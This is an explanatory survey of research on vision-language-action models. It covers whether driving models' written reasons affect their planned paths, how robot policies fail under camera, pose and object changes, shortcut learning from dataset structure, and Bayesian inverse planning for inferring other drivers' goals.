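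In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) first removed information during training. Their full model received camera images and text giving the car's speed, past positions and destination, and it wrote out its reasoning before planning a path. It scored 92.4 out of 100 in closed-loop tests. A version trained without reasoning scored 92.6, and a version trained without reasoning or images scored 92.5. A version with images and reasoning but without the text about the car's motion and destination scored 79.2.

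The models had learned to extend the car's own motion, the same shortcut seen in behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning did not fix this. When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, its score barely changed, at 92.2. When they reversed the sideways part of the car's past movement, the planned path reversed direction too. In every case they inspected, the written reasoning still described the correct turn.

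These results are strong evidence that a model can write sensible reasoning without using it to choose its actions. It is less certain how far they apply to other models. A model without cameras scores 92.5 on the test, so the test contains few situations where looking at the road matters, and reasoning about the road has little chance to help. Song and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write the training examples after giving it the driver's future path, the sort of hindsight that NVIDIA's labelling procedure is designed to exclude.

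Tests with more demanding situations suggest that images matter more than those scores imply. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the images from the input to a model called Impromptu-VLA. Its open-loop error rose by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, but its closed-loop safety score fell by 14.6%. In one scene, the model slowed for a stationary car when it had images but kept driving towards the car when it did not.

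However, Impromptu-VLA drove poorly even with its images intact, colliding in 76.6% of the closed-loop scenarios, compared with 79.3% without images. Some of the other results are hard to explain. Making the images very blurry lowered the safety score more than removing them did, and shuffling large blocks of the internal image data raised the score by 8%. Because the study tested only one model, and that model collided so often, it is stronger evidence for testing in closed loop than for any particular account of how the model uses its images.

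### Answering causal questions

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving models can answer questions about causes. In its opening example, a car drives through a junction on a green light while a pedestrian stands near the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The green light is a reason the car proceeds. The pedestrian does not affect the moving car yet but could by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The questions test whether a model can distinguish these three roles and predict what would happen if something in the scene were different.

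The 7,285 questions are about scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. An AI model drafted the causal graphs used to derive the answers, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the graphs. In a later check of 365 questions, the error rate was 0.82%.

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models. The general-purpose model Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6%. Since 83.3% of the questions have two possible answers and the rest have four, guessing would score 45.8%. Four driving models scored lower than that, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%.

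A model that understands the scene can still score below chance if it ignores the required answer format, because any answer that the scoring program could not interpret counted as wrong. Training on driving may have damaged Alpamayo-1.5's ability to answer questions more than its understanding of traffic. That would still matter to anyone who wanted to question the car about its decisions.

Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with path error (r = −0.1). If causal knowledge made models better drivers, the correlation should be clearly negative. But 13 models are too few to rule out a relation, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. The models also differ in size, training and design, and any of these could hide a benefit. Nor can the correlation show whether the reasons a particular model writes affect its path.

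Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan paths for altered scenes, such as one with a changed traffic light. UniDrive-VLA was the most accurate model in the original scenes, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but its error rose to 2.90 metres when the question specified a change. Some models overreacted to the changes, and others planned nearly the same paths as before. The reference paths for the altered scenes are synthetic because no human drove through those scenes, so some of the error may come from reasonable alternative responses.

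In an additional test, replacing Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning with text that prescribed different behaviour did not change the path, but the test covered only one scene.

### Editing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) carried out this kind of intervention on a much larger scale in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reason, changed the text, and had the model plan a path from the changed reason and the same images. For example, they might change a reason for moving left around a lorry into one for moving right.

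A model might react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. Manalu and colleagues therefore also made a paraphrase of each reason and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = distance(edited path, original path) − distance(paraphrase path, original path)

Suppose reversing the decision moves the path by an average of 0.9 metres, and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.3 metres. The change in meaning then accounts for the other 0.6 metres.

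To judge whether such an effect is large, they blanked the camera images, measured how far the path moved, and expressed each effect as a percentage of that distance. The table gives these percentages for three models on the same 349 recorded events, calculated from the distances that Manalu and colleagues report.

| Change to the reason | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 25.9% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
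| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17.1% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 10.1% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| Negate the decision | 1.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4.3% | 2.2% | 14.5% |

AutoVLA depends much more on having some text in place than on what the text means. A fourth model, ORION, followed a similar pattern. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, changing the meaning of the reason consistently moves the path, while deleting the reason has practically no more effect than paraphrasing it. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision had the largest effect of any change in meaning, at 19.46% of the blanking effect.

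The effect of blanking the images is a convenient scale but not a natural maximum, because a model that has never trained on blank images may behave erratically when it receives them, which would make every other effect look small. The largest effect was an average shift of 0.64 metres over the whole path and 2.09 metres at its end. A shift of that size could be reasonable if the edit only changed which side of an obstacle the car should pass, but it is far too small if the edit changed "keep going" to "stop". A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes steadily to a halt over six seconds ends up 30 metres behind one that keeps its speed, and is 10 metres behind it on average. Since the edits included changes of speed as well as direction, Alpamayo-1.5 probably did not carry out many of the edited decisions in full.

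Ignoring the edited reason may sometimes be right, because it contradicts what the cameras show, and a car should not stop for a pedestrian who exists only in the text. An ideal model would follow its reason when the images do not settle the decision and ignore it when the images clearly contradict it. Averages over all scenes cannot distinguish such a model from one that makes little use of its reasons in general.

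Manalu and colleagues also used an image editor to erase the object that a model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and then ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the erased object, so the text depends on the scene. But the new path did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first said it would move right around a stopped lorry, then after the edit said it would move left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed nearly the same.

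### Whether the car goes the way it says

In a simpler test, Manalu and colleagues changed neither the reason nor the images. They selected scenes in which a model's stated plan was to go left or right, and checked which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM. On the other dataset, the Alpamayo models did no better than chance, with matches in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1.

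AutoVLA also matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes on the data used for the Alpamayo models, so the dataset does not explain the difference. But "left" and "right" may describe different manoeuvres in AutoVLA's outputs and in those of the Alpamayo models. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests turns at junctions. The Alpamayo examples that Manalu and colleagues show are nudges, small movements to give an obstacle more room.

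The endpoint of a car's path is a poor test of whether the car carried out a nudge. NVIDIA's labelling rules define a nudge as a temporary shift, after which the car returns to its original position. A car that moves half a metre left to pass a lorry and then moves back has carried out the nudge correctly, but its path ends near the middle of the lane. Whether the endpoint counts as left or right then depends on any slight bend in the road. On a curve with a radius of 500 metres, a car that follows its lane for 60 metres ends up about 3.6 metres to one side of the direction it was facing at the start. A model that carried out every nudge correctly could therefore score close to 50% on this test.

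A fairer test would measure how far the car moves from the centre of its lane as it passes the obstacle. Until someone does this, 71 out of 155 is weak evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's driving contradicts its stated reasons. The lorry case is more convincing because the path stayed the same when the stated direction changed.

AutoVLA's high score is also limited evidence that its reasons influence its path. The model receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which can determine both its stated decision and its path, so the two could agree without either influencing the other. This fits the finding that changing the meaning of its reasons had little effect on its path. AutoVLA's reasons usually describe its turns correctly, while Alpamayo-1.5's reasons may describe its path less well but influence it more.

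### What the reasons may still be good for

Learning to give reasons could improve a model's driving even if the written text does not affect the path it plans. On this view, the reasons help mostly during training. To predict that a driver will move over because of a barrier, a model has to represent the barrier and its position. It can then use that representation directly when it plans the path.

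NVIDIA's results are compatible with this, since training with reasons reduced the error in difficult situations by 12% compared with training on the same clips without them. The finding that deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason hardly changes its path is also compatible with it. Song and colleagues' results count against it as a general rule, because their models gained nothing from reasoning, though their tests left little room for a gain. A direct test would train a model with reasons, then compare its closed-loop driving when it writes them and when it doesn't. If it drove equally well without writing them, an Alpamayo-R1 car could save 70 of the 99 milliseconds it takes to plan.

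There is also some evidence that training can increase the text's effect on the model's actions. Manalu and colleagues describe Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 as having the same architecture, but say that only Alpamayo-1.5 received reinforcement learning. (NVIDIA's paper on Alpamayo-R1 also describes reinforcement learning, but Manalu and colleagues treat the public version as having only fine-tuning.) Alpamayo-1.5 was more sensitive to all three kinds of change in meaning, and for two of them the effect was about six times as large. This is what one would hope for from a reward for agreement, but the two released models may also differ in other ways.

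Chembu and colleagues argue that such rewards harm a model's ability to reason about anything else by tying its reasoning to familiar paths. On their causal questions, Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model they matched it with. OpenREAD, a driving model whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 points below its own general-purpose counterpart. Their explanation is plausible but not established, because they compared so few matched pairs and counted badly formatted answers as wrong.

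For an accident investigator, a stated reason from one of these models is at best a lead. If a car drove into a closed lane after its model stated that the lane was clear, the investigator could rerun the model on the recorded images, first with the cones made more prominent and then with them erased. If the path did not change in either run, that would show that the cones did not influence the car's steering, whatever the model had written about them.

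## Robots in unfamiliar rooms and with unfamiliar objects

Vision-language-action models also control robots that clear tables, fold towels and put things away in drawers. These robots are easier to study than cars, because a researcher can move a tin of soup by eight centimetres, repeat the task and see whether the move makes the robot fail. Some policies that succeed 98% of the time in familiar conditions usually fail after such a change. Yet other robots have done housework in homes where nobody had collected training data.

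### Training a robot for many tasks

One widely tested policy is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) started with a vision-language model trained on web data, then trained it by behaviour cloning on robot demonstrations, with a written instruction as an extra input. About 400 hours of demonstrations came from wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These were the most relevant recordings but made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest included recordings of stationary arms in other homes and of various robots in laboratories, as well as captioned pictures from the web.

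When somebody tells the robot to clean a kitchen, the model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the next movements:

π(a, s | o, l) = π(s | o, l) × π(a | o, s)

Here l is the instruction, s the subtask, a the movements, and o the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. The instruction affects the movements only through the subtask, but the movements also depend directly on the images, as they do in Alpamayo-R1. If a scene always appears with the same task in the training data, the model can learn to act on the scene and ignore the instruction.

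### What can change around a robot

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, classify changes to a task by what they affect. A change is visual if the robot's first images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if a competent robot would have to move differently. Many changes are of more than one type, and the taxonomy, called STAR-Gen, divides the seven possible combinations into 22 narrower kinds of change.

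For the task "put carrot on plate", using a different tablecloth is a purely visual change, and calling the carrot "the orange object" is a purely semantic one. Using a heavier carrot that looks the same is a purely behavioural change. Moving the carrot or fitting a new gripper is both visual and behavioural, and replacing the carrot with a courgette is all three.

The distinction helps in interpreting test results. A robot that replayed one memorised movement would pass every purely visual test, because the right movement stays the same in all of them, but it would fail as soon as someone moved the carrot.

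Gao and colleagues tested three openly available policies on a real robot arm, running 885 trials across 55 variations of four tasks. The policies did poorly on most kinds of change. They generally did better with purely visual changes than with behavioural ones, except when the camera position changed. Training one policy, OpenVLA, on a much larger collection of robot data raised its success rate under combined visual and behavioural changes from 22% to 48%, but did not significantly help with new camera positions or with objects of a new size or shape.

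### Small changes to familiar tasks

Most developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists recent scores between 97.1% and 98.6%. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from barely visible differences in where the objects start. A high score therefore shows that a robot performs well in its training conditions, but is little evidence of how it would perform in new ones.

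*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap by changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the ten models tested. All four receive images from a camera facing the scene, and OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also have a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | WorldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
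| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 79.1 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 0.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 30.2 |
| Wording of instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 44.2 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 29.4 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 14.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 12.2 |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 39.4 |

Some of the camera changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. They moved the scene camera up to twice as far away and rotated it around the scene by up to 75 degrees. A person could still do the task from such an angle, but it is a harder test than an accidental bump to the camera. Failures from the new starting poses are harder to excuse, because the camera and the objects stay where they were.

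The last row of the table combines two changes with very different effects. When Fei and colleagues added irrelevant objects, several models, including π0, did almost as well as before. When they moved the target object, success fell sharply, as one would expect if a policy had memorised where the target usually is. Zhou and colleagues found an even sharper drop when they moved the objects. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. When they removed the target, the robot still reached for the target's usual position and closed its gripper.

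A robot might also fail because the object's new position is out of reach or blocked. To account for this, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, moved the target 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. On the standard positions, π0.5 and a model called X-VLA performed almost equally, succeeding in 98.2% and 97.8% of trials. On the new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% and X-VLA in 22.1%.

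These models plan a series of movements from each set of images, and the result for π0.5 depends on how many the robot carries out before replanning from new images. The user chooses this number, which is unrelated to training. With π0.5's default of 50 movements, or 2.5 seconds in this simulator, its success rate on the new positions was only 40.2%. Replanning after every 10 movements raised it to 89.5%. More frequent replanning lets a robot correct a reach that has started to miss, but it doesn't help every model. X-VLA hardly improved on the new positions, and its success rate on long tasks fell from 91.0% to 58.2% when it replanned after every 5 movements instead of every 30.

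Newer models still have trouble with moved cameras. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a version of NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 model succeeded in 63% of trials at the mildest level of camera shift, 46% at the middle level and 29% at the most severe.

### Whether robots follow the instruction

Rewording the instruction did less damage than most other changes in Fei and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the models make little use of the instruction rather than because they understand language well. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success at picking up a named object barely changed, though its success on longer tasks fell. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with "xxx" and observed almost the same movements as before.

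Ide and colleagues got the opposite result with ten tasks that all take place in one scene. They set up each trial for one task but gave the robot the instruction for another. Every model they tested carried out the new instruction in at least 75.8% of trials, and none carried out the original task.

These studies did not all use the same model, but the scenes probably explain much of the disagreement. If each training scene appears with only one task, a policy can identify the task from the images alone and ignore the words. When ten tasks share a scene, only the words reliably distinguish them, so the policy has to learn to use them.

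A policy can follow instructions and still fail easily when irrelevant text is added to them. Adding two neutral words to the correct instruction in the shared scene lowered the success rate of a small model, SmolVLA, by 61.6 percentage points. This weakness also distorted some results on LIBERO-Plus. Ide and colleagues confirmed users' reports that the benchmark's software adds technical settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to most instructions. Removing these settings raised the success rate of one version of SmolVLA on the object tasks from 7.3% to 59.0%. It changed the results of the eight other models, including OpenVLA-OFT and π0, by at most 8.2 points, so the added text cannot account for their largest drops.

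### Why a million demonstrations can still teach shortcuts

Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings from many laboratories, contains more than a million episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a can of cola instead. The training data included both tasks, but they came from different laboratories.

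Xing and colleagues blame the way the collection was put together. Each laboratory recorded its own few tasks, in its own room and from its own camera positions. The recordings within one dataset look much alike, and different datasets hardly overlap. The camera position then goes with the task because both depend on who made the recording:

camera position ← laboratory → task

The camera position is then a shortcut, like the dashboard light in the driving example.

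To measure how much the camera position reveals about the task, Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which is 0 if it reveals nothing and 1 if it reveals everything. For two datasets of equal weight that share no tasks or camera positions, it equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of camera positions within each dataset, measured in bits. If each laboratory recorded one task from one position, C is 0 and the position gives the task away completely. If each recorded four equally common tasks from four equally common positions, independently combined, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third. More variety within each laboratory weakens the shortcut, but as long as the datasets share nothing, some of it remains. Overlap between the datasets can remove it.

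They tested the remedy on a real robot arm. They trained π0 further on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own object and its own camera position. When they swapped the camera positions, the robot succeeded in only 20% of trials and often went for the wrong object. Adding demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both positions, raised success to 75% and eliminated the wrong choices. Generating artificial images of each original scene from the other camera position instead raised success to 55%.

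More variety can also make the problem worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, so each position now identified a task. Success with new combinations of task and position fell to zero for the one model they report.

The remedy used causal reasoning to decide what to record, but the policy was still an ordinary neural network with no causal graph. Someone first had to suspect that camera position was the shortcut. Xing and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment collection, and there could be many.

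### Homes absent from the training data

Physical Intelligence's results strongly support training on varied data. Black and colleagues tested the π0.5 model in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and it made consistent progress in all three homes. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put away half the dishes got about 50%.

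To measure the effect of variety, they trained versions of the model on housework recorded in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version received the same number of distinct examples, so any improvement came from the number of places, not the amount of data. Average performance in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as a control trained in the test homes themselves, so being in unfamiliar rooms reduced its performance very little.

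A model trained only on recordings from 104 locations did much worse than one also trained on data from other robots and the web. So did a model trained only on recordings from the test homes. Web data helped most when the instruction named a kind of object missing from the robot demonstrations.

An earlier study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), found that performance in new environments improves roughly as a power law in the number of training environments. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each environment, succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new environments. Each policy learned a single skill, whereas a household robot has to perform many skills in sequence.

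In September 2026, the robotics company Figure used a stricter measure to test its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes near San Francisco. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the humanoid robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole task without a person intervening for safety. In the living room, that meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys. The robots had practised the same three tasks elsewhere, but not in these homes or with these objects.

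凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. This success rate cannot be compared directly with scores for partial progress, such as the one for π0.5. A robot that puts away each of 14 toys with a probability of 96%, independently of the others, would score 96% for partial progress but clear the whole room only 56% of the time. That may satisfy someone who wants a tidier room, but someone who wants to leave the robot alone in the house will care more about the 44% of trials that fail.

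Figure attributes the result to Index, its large dataset of human behaviour. A model with the same design and task data, but without prior training on Index, succeeded in 9% of trials. The comparison isolates the effect of Index well, but the model without Index started from random weights. Most robot policies, including π0.5 and Figure's own previous model, start from a vision-language model trained on web data. The increase from 9% to 56% therefore doesn't show how much human behaviour data adds to that training.

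Google DeepMind has also trained robot models on varied data. Gao and colleagues, half of whom work there, compared its Gemini Robotics On-Device model with two others on 17 two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress, and 68 variations of those tasks. The DeepMind model made more progress than the others throughout, and it could follow an instruction translated into another language, which the others almost entirely failed to do. The researchers suspect that its vision-language model and design explain the difference, but they did not test this.

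Physical Intelligence reports in *π0.7* (2026) that its newer model, also called π0.7, used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry recordings. The company calls these results "the first signs of compositional generalization", which means recombining skills from different tasks.

Many users will still adapt a model to their own workplace. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets customers train the company's latest models further on their own recordings. Such training can undo some of the benefit of varied data. When Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on scripted demonstrations of one task, its success rate stayed at 100% on the standard positions but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% on the new ones. The loss was much smaller with the benchmark's own human demonstrations, averaging 6.6 percentage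 points across ten tasks. A customer who tested the robot only where the demonstrations took place would not notice either loss.

### World models and other built-in structure

A world model predicts what will happen next, such as what a robot's camera will show after the robot moves. A robot that can predict the results of its movements might adapt better than one that only copies demonstrations. WorldVLA, one of the models Fei and colleagues tested, combines the two approaches by learning to predict both images and actions.

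WorldVLA did badly in new conditions, as the table above shows. Much of this could be due to its lack of a wrist camera, so the fairest comparison is with OpenVLA-OFT without that camera. WorldVLA still had a lower success rate under every change. With a new background, for example, it succeeded 14.5% of the time, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 92.5% of the time. The models differ in other ways, and WorldVLA was weaker to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting images does harm. But a world model trained on the same narrow recordings can learn the same shortcuts. If the camera never moves in those recordings, they don't show how the scene looks from other positions.

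*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes DILL, a method meant to avoid this. The policy predicts a compressed representation of what comes next, rather than the full next image, and this representation is meant to be the same whatever the scene looks like. After training on only the original LIBERO tasks, the policy coped much better with visual changes. It remained sensitive to the wording of instructions and to the robot's starting pose, which is understandable because ignoring appearances does not help a robot reach an object from a new position.

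Ordinary training on varied data has a similar weakness. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with varied conditions. Its success rate with changed camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with changed starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The additional demonstrations came from the same software as the test, so the camera result shows that the model can learn a kind of variation included in its training. It is weaker evidence about kinds of variation absent from its training.

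A method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 66.0% with changed starting poses and 69.7% with changed camera positions. It describes each movement relative to a local frame of reference, which the policy chooses from what it observes, instead of using fixed coordinates for the whole room. When the arm starts somewhere else, the fixed coordinates of a reach change, but its description relative to a suitable local frame can stay much the same. This assumption is geometric rather than causal, but it helps in the way causal models are supposed to, by separating what a new situation changes from what stays the same. The two approaches started from different models, so the difference between 66.0% and 30.3% only roughly indicates how much the local frame contributes.

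## How a machine infers what a person believes and intends

If someone moves a wrench, a robot can still reach it by defining its reaching motion relative to the wrench. The mechanic who comes back for the wrench is harder to predict, because her next step depends on what she wants and believes. A camera can't record either, so the robot has to infer both from what she does.

The best-known method is Bayesian inverse planning, which starts with a person's actions and infers which goals and beliefs would make those actions sensible. It is called inverse because ordinary planning starts with a goal and finds the actions that would achieve it. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) traces the method to work in cognitive science by Baker and colleagues in 2007 and 2009.

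### Reasoning backwards from actions

For each combination of a goal g and a belief b, the machine calculates a probability from the observed actions a:

P(g, b | a) ∝ P(a | g, b) × P(g, b)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal and belief before the person did anything. The term before it is the likelihood, how probable the actions would be if the person had that goal and belief. The machine multiplies the two for every combination of goal and belief it considers, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. These results are the posterior.

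Suppose the mechanic walks to the top drawer after the robot has moved her wrench from there to the rack. She may want the wrench and believe it is still in the drawer, or she may want a screwdriver that really is there. Both explanations make the walk likely, but it counts strongly against a third, that she wants the wrench and knows it is on the rack. The robot needs the prior to choose between the first two. If she was loosening a nut before lunch, she probably wants the wrench.

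The likelihood requires a model of how people choose. If the model assumed that people always take the best action, one pointless step would reduce the probability of the true goal to zero. Most inverse planners therefore assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose good actions and choose worse ones less often. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes this as

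P(a | g, b) = exp(−β C(a)) / Σ exp(−β C(a′))

where C(a) is the cost of the best plan that begins with action a, given the person's goal and beliefs, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ that the person could take. The number β sets how reliably people choose the cheaper action.

Suppose a driver approaching a junction can either slow down or keep the same speed. Slowing down has a utility 3 units higher than keeping speed for a driver about to turn, and 3 units lower for one going straight. The parameter β measures how consistently drivers choose the action with the higher utility. If β is 1, 95% of drivers about to turn will slow down, and so will 5% of those going straight. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, a driver who slows down has a 95% probability of turning. If β is 0.1, that probability is only 57%. If β is 0, drivers choose at random, so the probability stays at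 50%.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) points out that this formula covers random departures from the best action but not other forms of limited rationality. Under this model, a nervous learner driver who slows at every junction would seem about to turn at each one.

### A patrol car that sweeps across the road

An invented example shows what the method can do in an unusual situation. A driverless car comes up behind a patrol car on a freeway. Its software considers two explanations for the patrol car's low speed: the officer is holding back traffic, with a prior of 0.02, or is merely slow, with a prior of 0.98. The patrol car then sweeps across all the lanes. An officer who is holding back traffic would do this with a probability of 0.6, and one who is merely slow with a probability of 0.005. The products are

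holding back traffic: 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.0120

merely slow: 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0049

The posterior probability that the officer is holding back traffic is 0.0120/0.0169, or 0.71. A second sweep multiplies the products by 0.6 and 0.005 again, which raises the posterior to 0.997. This assumes that the sweeps are independent given the officer's purpose. If the patrol car were just driving slowly and swerving around scattered debris, one sweep would make another likely, so the second would add little evidence.

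The software doesn't need recordings of a traffic break if it can infer that someone who wants to hold back traffic might well sweep across the lanes. A human driver who had never heard of the manoeuvre could respond correctly in roughly the same way.

Suppose the list of explanations had left out "holding back traffic". "Merely slow" would then have a prior of 1. After one sweep its posterior would be 0.005/0.005, which is still 1, and it would stay at 1 after a hundred sweeps. Bayes' rule only moves probability between the explanations on the list, so a missing explanation keeps its prior of zero however well it fits the evidence. The software would remain certain that the patrol car was merely slow, and might overtake it.

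Inverse planning fails in a new social situation when the software's set of possible beliefs and goals doesn't include the ones behind a person's behaviour. The software then can't infer them, even from strong evidence that a human observer would understand at once.

Two sweeps had a probability of only 0.000025 under the one remaining explanation, which is a warning that the explanation may be wrong, but dividing by the sum discards that number. An engineer could use this warning by adding an explanation called "something else", with a prior of 0.01 and a probability of 0.05 for each sweep. Its posterior would be 9% after one sweep, 50% after two and 91% after three. The car would then have good reason to hang back, although it still could not predict what the officer would do next.

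### Using other drivers' goals to plan

Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, built inverse planning into a simulated car. Their system, IGP2, lists the possible goals of each nearby vehicle, mostly the ends of the roads in view. For each goal it compares two trips. One is the best possible trip from where the vehicle first appeared, with reward r̂. The other begins with the vehicle's actual movements and then continues as well as possible, with reward r̄. The likelihood is

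exp(β(r̄ − r̂))

so it is 1 for a goal that the vehicle has pursued perfectly and falls as its movements make less sense for that goal. The car then simulates possible futures, drawing the other vehicles' goals at random according to their probabilities, and picks the manoeuvre that does best on average.

In one test, the car had to enter a road while another vehicle slowed down and stopped at the junction. Stopping would make no sense for a driver going straight on, so IGP2 inferred that the vehicle was waiting to turn and would have to let oncoming traffic pass first. That wait gave the car time to enter. The car completed the scenario in 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for a version that assumed other vehicles would keep their speed and 12.9 for one that always waited for priority traffic to clear.

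Another test resembles the patrol car problem. A driver stops short of a queue to leave a gap for the autonomous car. Heading for a road exit does not explain the stop, because stopping does not help the driver reach one. IGP2 could infer that the driver was being courteous because its designers had anticipated this behaviour and written a rule that adds a "stopping goal" when a vehicle halts in such a place.

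Albrecht and colleagues also tested a version that planned only for each vehicle's most probable goal. It was slightly faster in two of the four scenarios. But when they made another vehicle slow down as if to exit or stop and then suddenly accelerate, this version had collisions in 2–3% of trials, while the full system had none. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) reports a similar result in newer simulations. A planner that used only its best guess about the other agent's aims drove too aggressively, and both agents sometimes entered an intersection at once and had to brake. Planning for all the possible aims, weighted by their probability, was safer and more efficient.

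In IGP2's tests, the other vehicles' manoeuvres came from the same short list that IGP2 used to interpret them. The results therefore show that the method works when other drivers behave roughly as it assumes, but they are much weaker evidence that it works with human drivers.

Inverse planning can also help a car infer the presence of objects it cannot see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) describes GOFI, a related system that estimates the probability of hidden objects along with other drivers' goals, and plans for both. Suppose a van in the next lane brakes on an apparently empty road. If the prior probability of a pedestrian hidden in front of the van is 1%, and the van would brake 90% of the time with a pedestrian there and 2% of the time without one, the braking raises that probability to 31%, which is easily enough to justify slowing down.

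The inference works only if somebody else can see what the car cannot. Otherwise the car has to rely on general knowledge. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the road, which should warn a driver that a child may follow.

### Drivers who respond to the car

Another driver's goal can also change in response to what the car does. A driver on a freeway may decide to let the car in only after it starts to edge across. To predict this, the car has to reason about what the driver will think the car is doing, which is called nested reasoning.

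Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made the driver's response part of the car's plan. The car chooses its own actions u_R, starting from the situation x, to maximise

R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

where R_R is the car's reward and u_H* is the driver's predicted response. The prediction assumes that the driver will do whatever maximises a reward function R_H, given the car's actions. The researchers estimated R_H by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make people's recorded driving close to the best possible.

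A car that uses this formula may merge in front of a driver because it predicts that the driver will brake, whereas a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind. Without being programmed to, the simulated car also learned to block two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and to back up slightly at an intersection so that a person would go first.

The formula treats the driver's response as a function of the car's whole plan u_R, so it assumes that the driver can tell what the car is about to do. It also includes only one round of reasoning, in which the driver responds to the car but does not try to influence it.

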